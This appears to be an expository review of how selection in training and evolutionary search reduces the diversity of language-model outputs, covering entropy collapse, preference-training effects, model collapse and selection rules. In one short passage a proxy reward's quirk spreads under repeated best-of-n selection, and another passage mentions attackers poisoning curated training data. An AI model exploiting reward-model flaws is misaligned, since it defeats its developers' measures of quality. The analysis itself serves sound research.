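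Later tests of the covariance formula gave conflicting results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 training runs, excluding failed runs. The formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of them, with a typical error of 12.7%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the covariance and step-to-step changes in entropy. The paper suggests that the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than is used in practice. Step-by-step measurements are also noisier than comparisons between checkpoints, which may explain part of the disagreement.

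If a few tokens with very high covariance cause much of the loss of entropy, a developer can restrict only those tokens. Cui and colleagues tried this after simpler remedies had failed. An entropy bonus had little effect at a weight of 0.001 and made entropy explode at 0.01. At 0.005 it kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy. A KL penalty also stabilised entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

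The better version of their method applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide from a software library for this kind of training, this version kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO's after GRPO's had levelled off. Compared with GRPO, it also raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. So plain GRPO removed more entropy than was necessary for the accuracy it reached.

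### Diversity before and after reward training

Token entropy can fall without a reader noticing any difference, so other researchers have compared the texts themselves. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that their model trained by reinforcement learning wrote less varied summaries of a given post than one trained by imitation. Both models are now several generations old, and the post being summarised limits how much the summaries can vary.

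Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, followed a more recent model, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, through its training. They asked it to continue poems and measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between the embeddings of continuations of the same poem. An embedding represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers.

| Stage | Diversity | Share of the previous stage |
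|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | |
| After imitating worked examples | 20.8% | 46% |
| After training on preferences | 10.8% | 52% |

Each stage removed about half of the remaining diversity, but the first removed more than twice as many percentage points. That first drop happened before any reward was used, as did most of the loss in one branch of Olmo 3. Part of it may be harmless, because a base model often produces text unrelated to the request, which makes its outputs look diverse. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers without sampling new ones. It has the same ideal target as KL-regularised reward training but uses a different training method, so the second drop does not measure the effect of policy gradients.

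A different prompt recovered much of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked the model for several continuations at once, each with an estimate of its probability. After preference training, this prompt gave a diversity of about 30%, nearly three times that from asking directly.

People also noticed the difference in a separate test, where 30 raters for each task scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Changing the prompt raised the average score from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes, from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems and from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories. Training had made the alternatives unlikely in response to the usual prompt but had not removed them from the model.

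### Similarity among deployed models

The best-known evidence that finished models produce similar outputs is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which studied repetition within models and similarity between them. In its main example, 25 models each responded 50 times to a request for a metaphor about time. According to the paper, the responses form two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

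Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A language model labelled the metaphors for time in each of the 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares sum to more than 100% because some answers used several metaphors. Of the 2,150 answers from 43 other models that the original authors supplied, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving.

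The original description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers were at least as concentrated as it implied. Among the 617 new answers that settled on a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. (This is e^H, where H is the entropy, and equals the number of equally common options that would have the same entropy.) Time was also an unusually favourable example, as one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

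The broader measurements in *Artificial Hivemind* count how many pairs of answers have an embedding similarity above 0.8. The paper compares these pairs with answers to unrelated prompts, whose typical similarity is about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this too easy a test, because two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. In their data, 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

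Neither study collected answers from people, who might also compare time to a river. A survey of finished models also can't show which stage of training made them alike. Companies train their models on overlapping text and sometimes on one another's outputs, which could make the models similar without any selection on a reward.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the loss to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. A reward model trained on their choices would learn this preference along with their judgements of quality:

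reward = true quality + α·ln p_ref + noise

Here p_ref is the answer's probability under the reference policy, and α measures how much raters favour likely text. Putting this reward into the KL-regularised optimum gives answers of equal quality a probability proportional to

p_ref^(1 + α/β)

Any positive α therefore makes common answers more dominant. If α = β, two equally good answers that start at a ratio of three to one end up at nine to one instead of keeping their original ratio.

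To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings, and checked whether the likelier answer in each pair had a higher helpfulness score. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, with margins of 0.07, depending on which of two large base models supplied the probabilities.

These figures can't go straight into the formula, because the estimates use average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, 0.57 per unit of the average is 0.0057 per nat of the total. If the ratings and the reward are on the same scale, the exponent at β = 0.01 is about 1.6, which turns a ratio of three to one into 5.6 to one. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 1.06, and the effect almost disappears.

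Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality. The more likely one may be clearer or better organised, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it. Some of the estimated bias could therefore reflect real differences in helpfulness, although the effect on diversity would be the same.

The direction of the reward explains the early loss of diversity better than selection intensity does. GRPO applies roughly the same intensity to every prompt on which the answers' scores differ, but Cui and colleagues found a higher covariance on easy prompts, where the model's likely answers are more often right, than on hard ones. A preference for familiar text would have a similar effect on jokes and poems, where no checker can determine which answer is right. Intensity matters more as training continues, because its contribution grows with the square of I, whereas the contribution of direction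 grows in proportion to I. Neither explains the variety that Tulu 3 lost while imitating examples, or the drift that sampling causes among equally good answers.

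## Repeated rounds of selection

Reward training selects in many small steps. Developers can also select in a few large rounds, using the winners of each round to produce the next round's candidates. They can retrain a language model on its own best outputs, which changes the source of all later candidates. Or they can leave the model unchanged and have it rewrite the best candidates found so far, which serves as the mutation step of an evolutionary search.

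### Retraining on winners

To retrain on winners, a developer samples n outputs for each of many prompts, fine-tunes the model to imitate the highest-scoring output for each, and repeats the process with the new model. If fine-tuning reproduces the winners' distribution exactly, the second round starts from the output distribution of best-of-n. The n^t rule for repeated tournaments then applies, so five rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-1,024, with a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats.

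The five rounds select very strongly with 20 samples per prompt instead of 1,024, and the final model needs only one sample per answer. But the proxy's mistakes also take fewer samples to find. The table uses the earlier reward model, which is perfect except that it gives the top score to a quirk that occurs in one answer in 1,000.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | KL (nats) | Answers with the quirk | Gain in true reward (standard deviations) |
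|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 6.2% | 2.20 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 22.6% | 2.19 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 64.1% | 1.17 |

About one winner in 250 has the quirk in the first round, so a developer could easily miss it, but most answers have it by the fifth round.

Real retraining follows the n^t rule only loosely. Finite samples remove more diversity than the rule predicts, as they do in repeated tournaments. If a kind of answer makes up one winner in 1,000 and the developer trains on 2,000 winners, the training set has a 14% chance of containing no example of it. If it contained none, a model that copied the training set exactly would never produce that kind of answer again. These losses occur even without selection. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a language model that trains only on its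 own outputs eventually collapses to a single outcome.

Incomplete fitting has the opposite effect. Suppose fine-tuning moves the model only halfway, to an equal mixture of its old distribution and the winners'. A rare top-scoring output then becomes 2.5 times as likely in each round of best-of-4, instead of 4 times. Over five rounds, its probability rises about 98-fold instead of 1,024-fold.

A fine-tuned model also generalises, so it can write answers that were not among the winners. These new answers may restore some of the variety that selection removed, or add kinds of answer that the original model rarely gave.

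### Retraining on what people keep

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the long-run result of such a loop. Their example is an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. The user enlarges a favourite, and the enlarged pictures end up in the training data of later models.

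If people pick one of K outputs with probability proportional to e^r, each round of selection is soft best-of-n with β = 1. As K grows, each round approaches roulette-wheel selection over the model's whole output distribution, with weights e^r. In that limit, retraining for t rounds gives the same distribution as reward training with a KL penalty of β = 1/t.

For any K of 2 or more, they prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

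((K − 1)/K)·Var(e^r)/e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward the model can reach. This resembles the plain roulette wheel's gain, σ²/M, with e^r as the fitness and the maximum in place of the mean. Since the reward cannot rise forever, its variance has to shrink to zero. If the top-scoring outputs have some probability at the start, the model converges to its original distribution restricted to those outputs.

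Ferbach and colleagues conclude that the model "will lose diversity", but how much it loses depends on how many outputs share the top reward. As with the KL-regularised optimum, a reward that only marks answers right or wrong keeps the right answers in their original proportions to one another, but a finely graded reward may leave only one output.

Mixing original data into every round prevents the collapse. Suppose a developer adds λ curated outputs for each original example. If each new model fits this mixture exactly, the original distribution makes up 1/(1 + λ) of it, so no output ever falls below that fraction of its original probability. Repeated best-of-n on its own guarantees no such minimum. With equal amounts of original and curated data, every output keeps at least half its original probability, and the total variation distance from the original distribution is at most one half.

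Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence from the original distribution stays below −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)), provided λ is less than 1/(K − 1). With K = 4 and one curated output for every five original examples, the limit is 0.92 nats.

The theory was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images, of which 2,500 were kept, and was then retrained.

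- When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the outputs collapsed to aeroplanes.
- When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely, the mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier is surer of some classes than others.
- When they used the second reward but mixed in two real images for every curated one, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

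*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found the same drift towards aeroplanes when people curated honestly. When attackers manipulated the curation, a limited amount of real data did not protect the model.

Several reward functions can also take the place of fresh data. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain conditions, curating with several reward functions leads to a stable distribution that covers the outputs each one scores highest. For example, suppose half the curators keep only photographs and half keep only cartoons. As long as each curator sees at least one picture of the preferred kind, the next training set is half photographs and half cartoons, whatever mix the current model produces, so selection gives more weight to the rarer kind.

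### Diversity of text from round to round

In experiments on text, repeated selection has not always reduced diversity. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports on expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own correct solutions to maths problems. Over the first two rounds, diversity rose for both a 7-billion- and a 13-billion-parameter model, whether measured by distinct texts or distinct sequences of calculations. After that, the variety of calculations levelled off or fell slightly, but by the fourth round every solution from the larger model was worded differently.

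These results fit the theory better than a steady collapse in diversity would. The reward scored answers only as right or wrong, so it did not favour one correct method over another, and fine-tuning evidently introduced new solutions. Most of the continued rise in distinct texts may have come from differences in wording.

Other loops did lose diversity. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), a single self-trained model's answers to MATH benchmark problems became significantly less diverse over successive rounds. A group of models, each trained on different data, kept its diversity on one measure and increased it on another. *DIVE* (2025) compared plain self-improvement with a method that chooses training examples partly for diversity. The second method produced more varied answers in every round on all six measures, and the difference grew with the number of rounds.

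A fall in diversity over several rounds may have causes other than selection. *No Model Required* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Guo and colleagues, who repeatedly fine-tuned models on generated text. Sentence structure lost variety faster than vocabulary or meaning did, and the loss was greatest in creative tasks.

How quickly variety falls also depends on the model. *Break Step* (2026) tested the same loop on eight models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. In each round, a model continued 4,200 prompts, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. Keeping half the continuations can at most double the share of any kind of text, whichever model wrote it. Yet four of the models lost variety of wording fastest, three lost it more slowly, and one lost it slowest. The proportion discarded was the same for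 all eight, so it can't explain why they differed.

### Selection rules in language-model search

In an evolutionary search, the language model performs mutation and crossover. It receives one or more selected candidates, often with comments on their faults, and writes new ones. As with best-of-n, the model can still propose ideas that the search has discarded.

Researchers have used this method on several kinds of text, with widely different selection rules. *Promptbreeder* (2023) and *EvoPrompt* (2023) evolve prompts. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) presents Mind Evolution, which evolves answers such as travel plans. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) also evolves answers, while *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) and *CUCo* (2026) evolve programs. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) uses a simple search to compare models on several tasks.

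| System | How it chooses parents | Which candidates it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| *Promptbreeder* | Better of two | A mutated copy of the winner replaces the loser |
| *EvoPrompt* | Plain roulette wheel | Best N of the N old and N new prompts |
| Mind Evolution | Exponential roulette wheel | All except duplicates, until it resets an island |
| *ShinkaEvolve* | At random, weighted by score and number of offspring | Rejects programs too similar to existing ones |
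| *CUCo* | At random, weighted by score, within separate groups | Stores every program it has tested |
| *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* | Plain roulette wheel within the top 20% | Best N after removing duplicates |
| *OpenDeepThink* | Top three quarters, once each | Top quarter, alongside the rewritten answers |

The table omits the best-known system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that improves algorithms by changing their code (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the published description of AlphaEvolve's database mentions two methods for preserving diversity, islands and MAP-Elites, but gives no further details. Without those details, AlphaEvolve's selection intensity cannot be calculated.

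Lee and colleagues' "Boltzmann tournament" samples parents with probability proportional to an exponential of their scores, so despite its name, it follows the formulas for the exponential wheel rather than those for tournaments.

Very little of EvoPrompt's selection comes from its roulette wheel. If the prompts have an average accuracy of 75% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the wheel's selection intensity is 3/75, or 0.04. EvoPrompt then applies truncation selection by keeping the best half of the old and new prompts, which gives each survivor weight 2 and the rest weight 0. For normally distributed scores, this step has an intensity of 0.80, about 20 times the wheel's. The top-20% rule in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* has an intensity of at least 1.40 before roulette-wheel selection is applied.

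OpenDeepThink uses a gentler rule, in which the top quarter of the answers count twice (once unchanged and once rewritten), the middle half count once, and the bottom quarter are dropped. These weights give an intensity of 0.64 for normal scores and a total variation distance of 0.25. Pairwise tournaments have the same distance and an intensity of 0.56, but they lose 43% of the population in a round because of chance, while OpenDeepThink loses exactly 25%. OpenDeepThink's ranking is still a proxy, because it comes from the language model's own comparisons between answers.

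Some systems leave part of the choice to the language model. *PAIR* (Ali, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) has a model pair up parents for a route-planning problem based on their quality, their differences and how well they would combine. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), an agent receives high-scoring programs from neighbouring groups and chooses whether to use them. These choices have no fixed selection weight, but researchers could estimate one by recording which candidates the model picks.

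### Comparisons over many generations

Anand (2026) compared selection rules in *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models*, measuring both diversity and quality. The candidates were ways of compressing a language model rather than texts. Each stored 196 of the model's weight matrices with 2, 4 or 8 bits per weight, under a fixed limit on total size. Fitness was how well the compressed model predicted text.

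Anand ran a genetic algorithm for 30 generations with two selection rules, pairwise tournaments and Alternis. Alternis lines up the population as worst, best, second-worst, second-best and so on, and uses three neighbours as parents. A third method generated random candidates. The table shows averages over ten runs of each method. Distance is the average number of matrices on which two members of the population differ. Lower prediction error is better.

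| Method | Distance at start | Distance at end | Best prediction error at start | Best prediction error at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise tournaments | 70.8 | 14.8 | 3.774 | 3.739 |
| Alternis | 70.8 | 30.2 | 3.774 | 3.768 |
| Random candidates | 70.8 | 69.9 | 3.774 | 3.774 |

Tournaments lost the most diversity and found the best candidates. The random method also lacked mutation and crossover, so only the comparison between the first two rows isolates the effect of the selection rule. The candidates found by tournaments predicted new text better than the standard four-bit version in all ten runs. But on a multiple-choice science test, the chosen tournament candidate answered 156 of 400 questions correctly and the standard version answered 163, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

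Selection intensity explains only part of the lost diversity. Alternis's intensity is about 0.04 for normally distributed scores, based on how often each rank can be among its three neighbours, compared with 0.56 for pairwise tournaments. Yet Alternis lost more than half of the initial distance. Both rules used at most three parents for a population of about 17, so in each generation at least 14 members left no offspring. So few parents would reduce diversity quickly even if they were chosen at random.

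Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria (2022), in *Diagnostic metrics for characterizing selection schemes*, studied much longer runs, with 512 candidates over 50,000 generations. One of their tests had 100 equally good goals, but each candidate could pursue only one. They ran each selection rule 50 times.

With tournaments of eight, every final population had converged on one goal. The same happened when only the best eight candidates became parents. The first rule has an intensity of 1.42 and the second about 2.5, but over so many generations the difference no longer mattered. Three rules that look at more than a candidate's total score kept several goals:

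- Lexicase selection considers one test at a time, in random order, and keeps only the candidates that do best on it, until one is left. A specialist can win whenever its own test comes first.
- Phenotypic fitness sharing divides a candidate's score by a measure of how many others behave similarly.
- Nondominated sorting favours candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on every goal. It also uses fitness sharing, and kept the most goals of the three.

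Keeping several options helps when the best one is not obvious at first. In another test, candidates could follow many paths that looked alike early on, but only one led to the best solution. Lexicase selection consistently found high-scoring solutions, while tournaments found them only in the few runs where the population happened to settle on a good path. But when candidates had to get worse before they could improve, lexicase did worse than every other rule and no better than random selection.

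Changing the score can preserve diversity without changing the tournament. In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) evolved formulas to fit sets of data, using tournaments of seven for 2,000 generations. When they tested the formulas on a random 10% of the training cases in each generation instead of on every case, the population contained many more formulas with distinct patterns of error. Its diversity was close to that of populations evolved with a version of lexicase selection that used every case.

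Within each generation, the tournament's selection intensity was the same as before, about 1.35 for normally distributed scores. But a formula that fits one subset well may fit the next badly, so the same formulas don't keep winning. The new scores act like the redrawn noise in the Die4 game. In most of the tests, the final formulas were at least as accurate on unseen data as those from full testing, and took a tenth of the evaluations. Full testing did better on some small problems.

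### Preserving diversity under strong selection

A search can use a high selection intensity and still keep its options open if it creates new candidates quickly enough. Suppose that after selection, a share μ of the copies mutate into something new, and let c be the probability that two members of the new population have the same parent. Two members are identical only if neither has mutated and their parents were the same or identical. The chance of this settles at

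F = (1 − μ)²·c/(1 − (1 − μ)²·(1 − c))

For tournaments of ten in a population of 256, c is about 0.021. Without mutation, all members eventually become identical. With mutation, the chance that two members are identical settles at 50% for μ = 1% and 8% for μ = 10%. The calculation assumes that a candidate's rank in one round is unrelated to its descendants' ranks in the next. A search needs good candidates to have good offspring, and when they do, more of the population will be alike.

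A language model rewrites nearly every candidate, so exact copies are rare, but many rewrites keep the same idea. For diversity of ideas, μ should count only the rewrites that introduce a new idea. ShinkaEvolve raises this stricter μ by comparing programs' embeddings and rejecting programs that are too similar to existing ones. Hutter and Legg warn in *Fitness Uniform Optimization* that too much mutation makes the search random and inefficient.

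Splitting candidates into separate groups, called islands, slows the spread of a strong candidate. It can take over its own island in a few rounds, but it can reach the others only by migrating. With the same budget of 800 candidates, Mind Evolution solved 87.5% of the hardest trip-planning problems using four islands and 77.4% using one. Lee and colleagues did not measure diversity, and their islands were far from isolated, because each sent copies of its five best plans to the next island every generation.

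The choice of candidates to copy affected Mind Evolution's results. Every three generations, Mind Evolution replaces the populations of the two weakest islands with strong plans from elsewhere. It solved 91.1% of the problems in a travel-planning benchmark when it took the five highest-scoring plans, and 95.6% when it used a language model to choose five clearly different plans from the top 15.

Retraining can also use islands. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divided the same amount of self-generated data among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models and retrained them repeatedly. A single model predicted text best for the first few rounds, but its predictions then deteriorated quickly, and the best number of models rose with the number of rounds. The loop had no selection step, so the result shows that islands help against the losses that retraining causes without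 selection.

MAP-Elites limits competition more directly. It sorts programs into a grid by features such as length, and a new program can replace an existing one only if it falls in the same cell and scores higher, so the best program can take over at most one cell. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search-engine algorithms, keeps a grid on each island and sorts programs by code length and difference from other programs. The paper argues that always mutating the best candidate would quickly stall the search.

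In tests for *CodeEvolve* (2025), the search beat AlphaEvolve's results when it used MAP-Elites, but not when new candidates only had to beat the worst member of the population. The MAP-Elites grid protects variety only in the features it measures, so it may keep a long program and a short one that use the same method. In OpenEvolve, an open-source system, the grid supplies extra programs for the language model to read but doesn't change how parents are selected, according to *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026).

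A simpler safeguard is to choose some parents without looking at their scores. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) mixes uniform selection with a rule that favours high scorers. If the search chooses uniformly 20% of the time, no candidate's weight can fall below 0.2. Original data provides a similar floor in retraining.

Hutter and Legg's method favours candidates with uncommon scores. It chooses a score level uniformly at random, then a candidate at that level. High scorers are usually rare early in a search, so this can select strongly for quality. Suppose that of 100 candidates, 60 score 1, 25 score 2, 10 score 3, 4 score 4 and 1 scores 5. One round of the method raises the mean from 1.61 to 3, a selection intensity of 1.56. A tournament of seven raises it by almost the same amount. The table shows the expected share at each level over three rounds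 without mutation.

| Score | Start | Uniform over levels, after 1, 2 or 3 rounds | Tournament of 7, after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 38% | 8% | 0% |
| 4 | 4% | 20% | 23% | 53% | 3% |
| 5 | 1% | 20% | 7% | 39% | 97% |

Once the levels are equally common, Hutter and Legg's method has a selection intensity of zero and stops changing the mix. If mutation then produces a candidate that scores 6, the new level gets a sixth of the picks, and selection for quality starts again. The method preserves variety between levels, but candidates with the same score can still disappear by chance.

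Fitness sharing works in a similar way but needs a measure of how alike candidates are. If there are two equally good groups of candidates and the search divides each candidate's score by the size of its group, a roulette wheel picks each group half the time, whatever their sizes. Sinha and colleagues made the same correction to policy gradients by dividing each reward by the output's frequency.

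Selecting for uncommon scores suits a search for one excellent program better than it suits retraining. Hutter and Legg say they aim to find a single best candidate, so it doesn't matter if most of the population is poor. A model retrained on the mix in the table would give the worst kind of answer 20% of the time. The method also depends heavily on the accuracy of the highest scores. If the only candidate that scores 5 got that score because of a reward-model error, it receives 20% of the picks in the first round, compared with 7% under the tournament.
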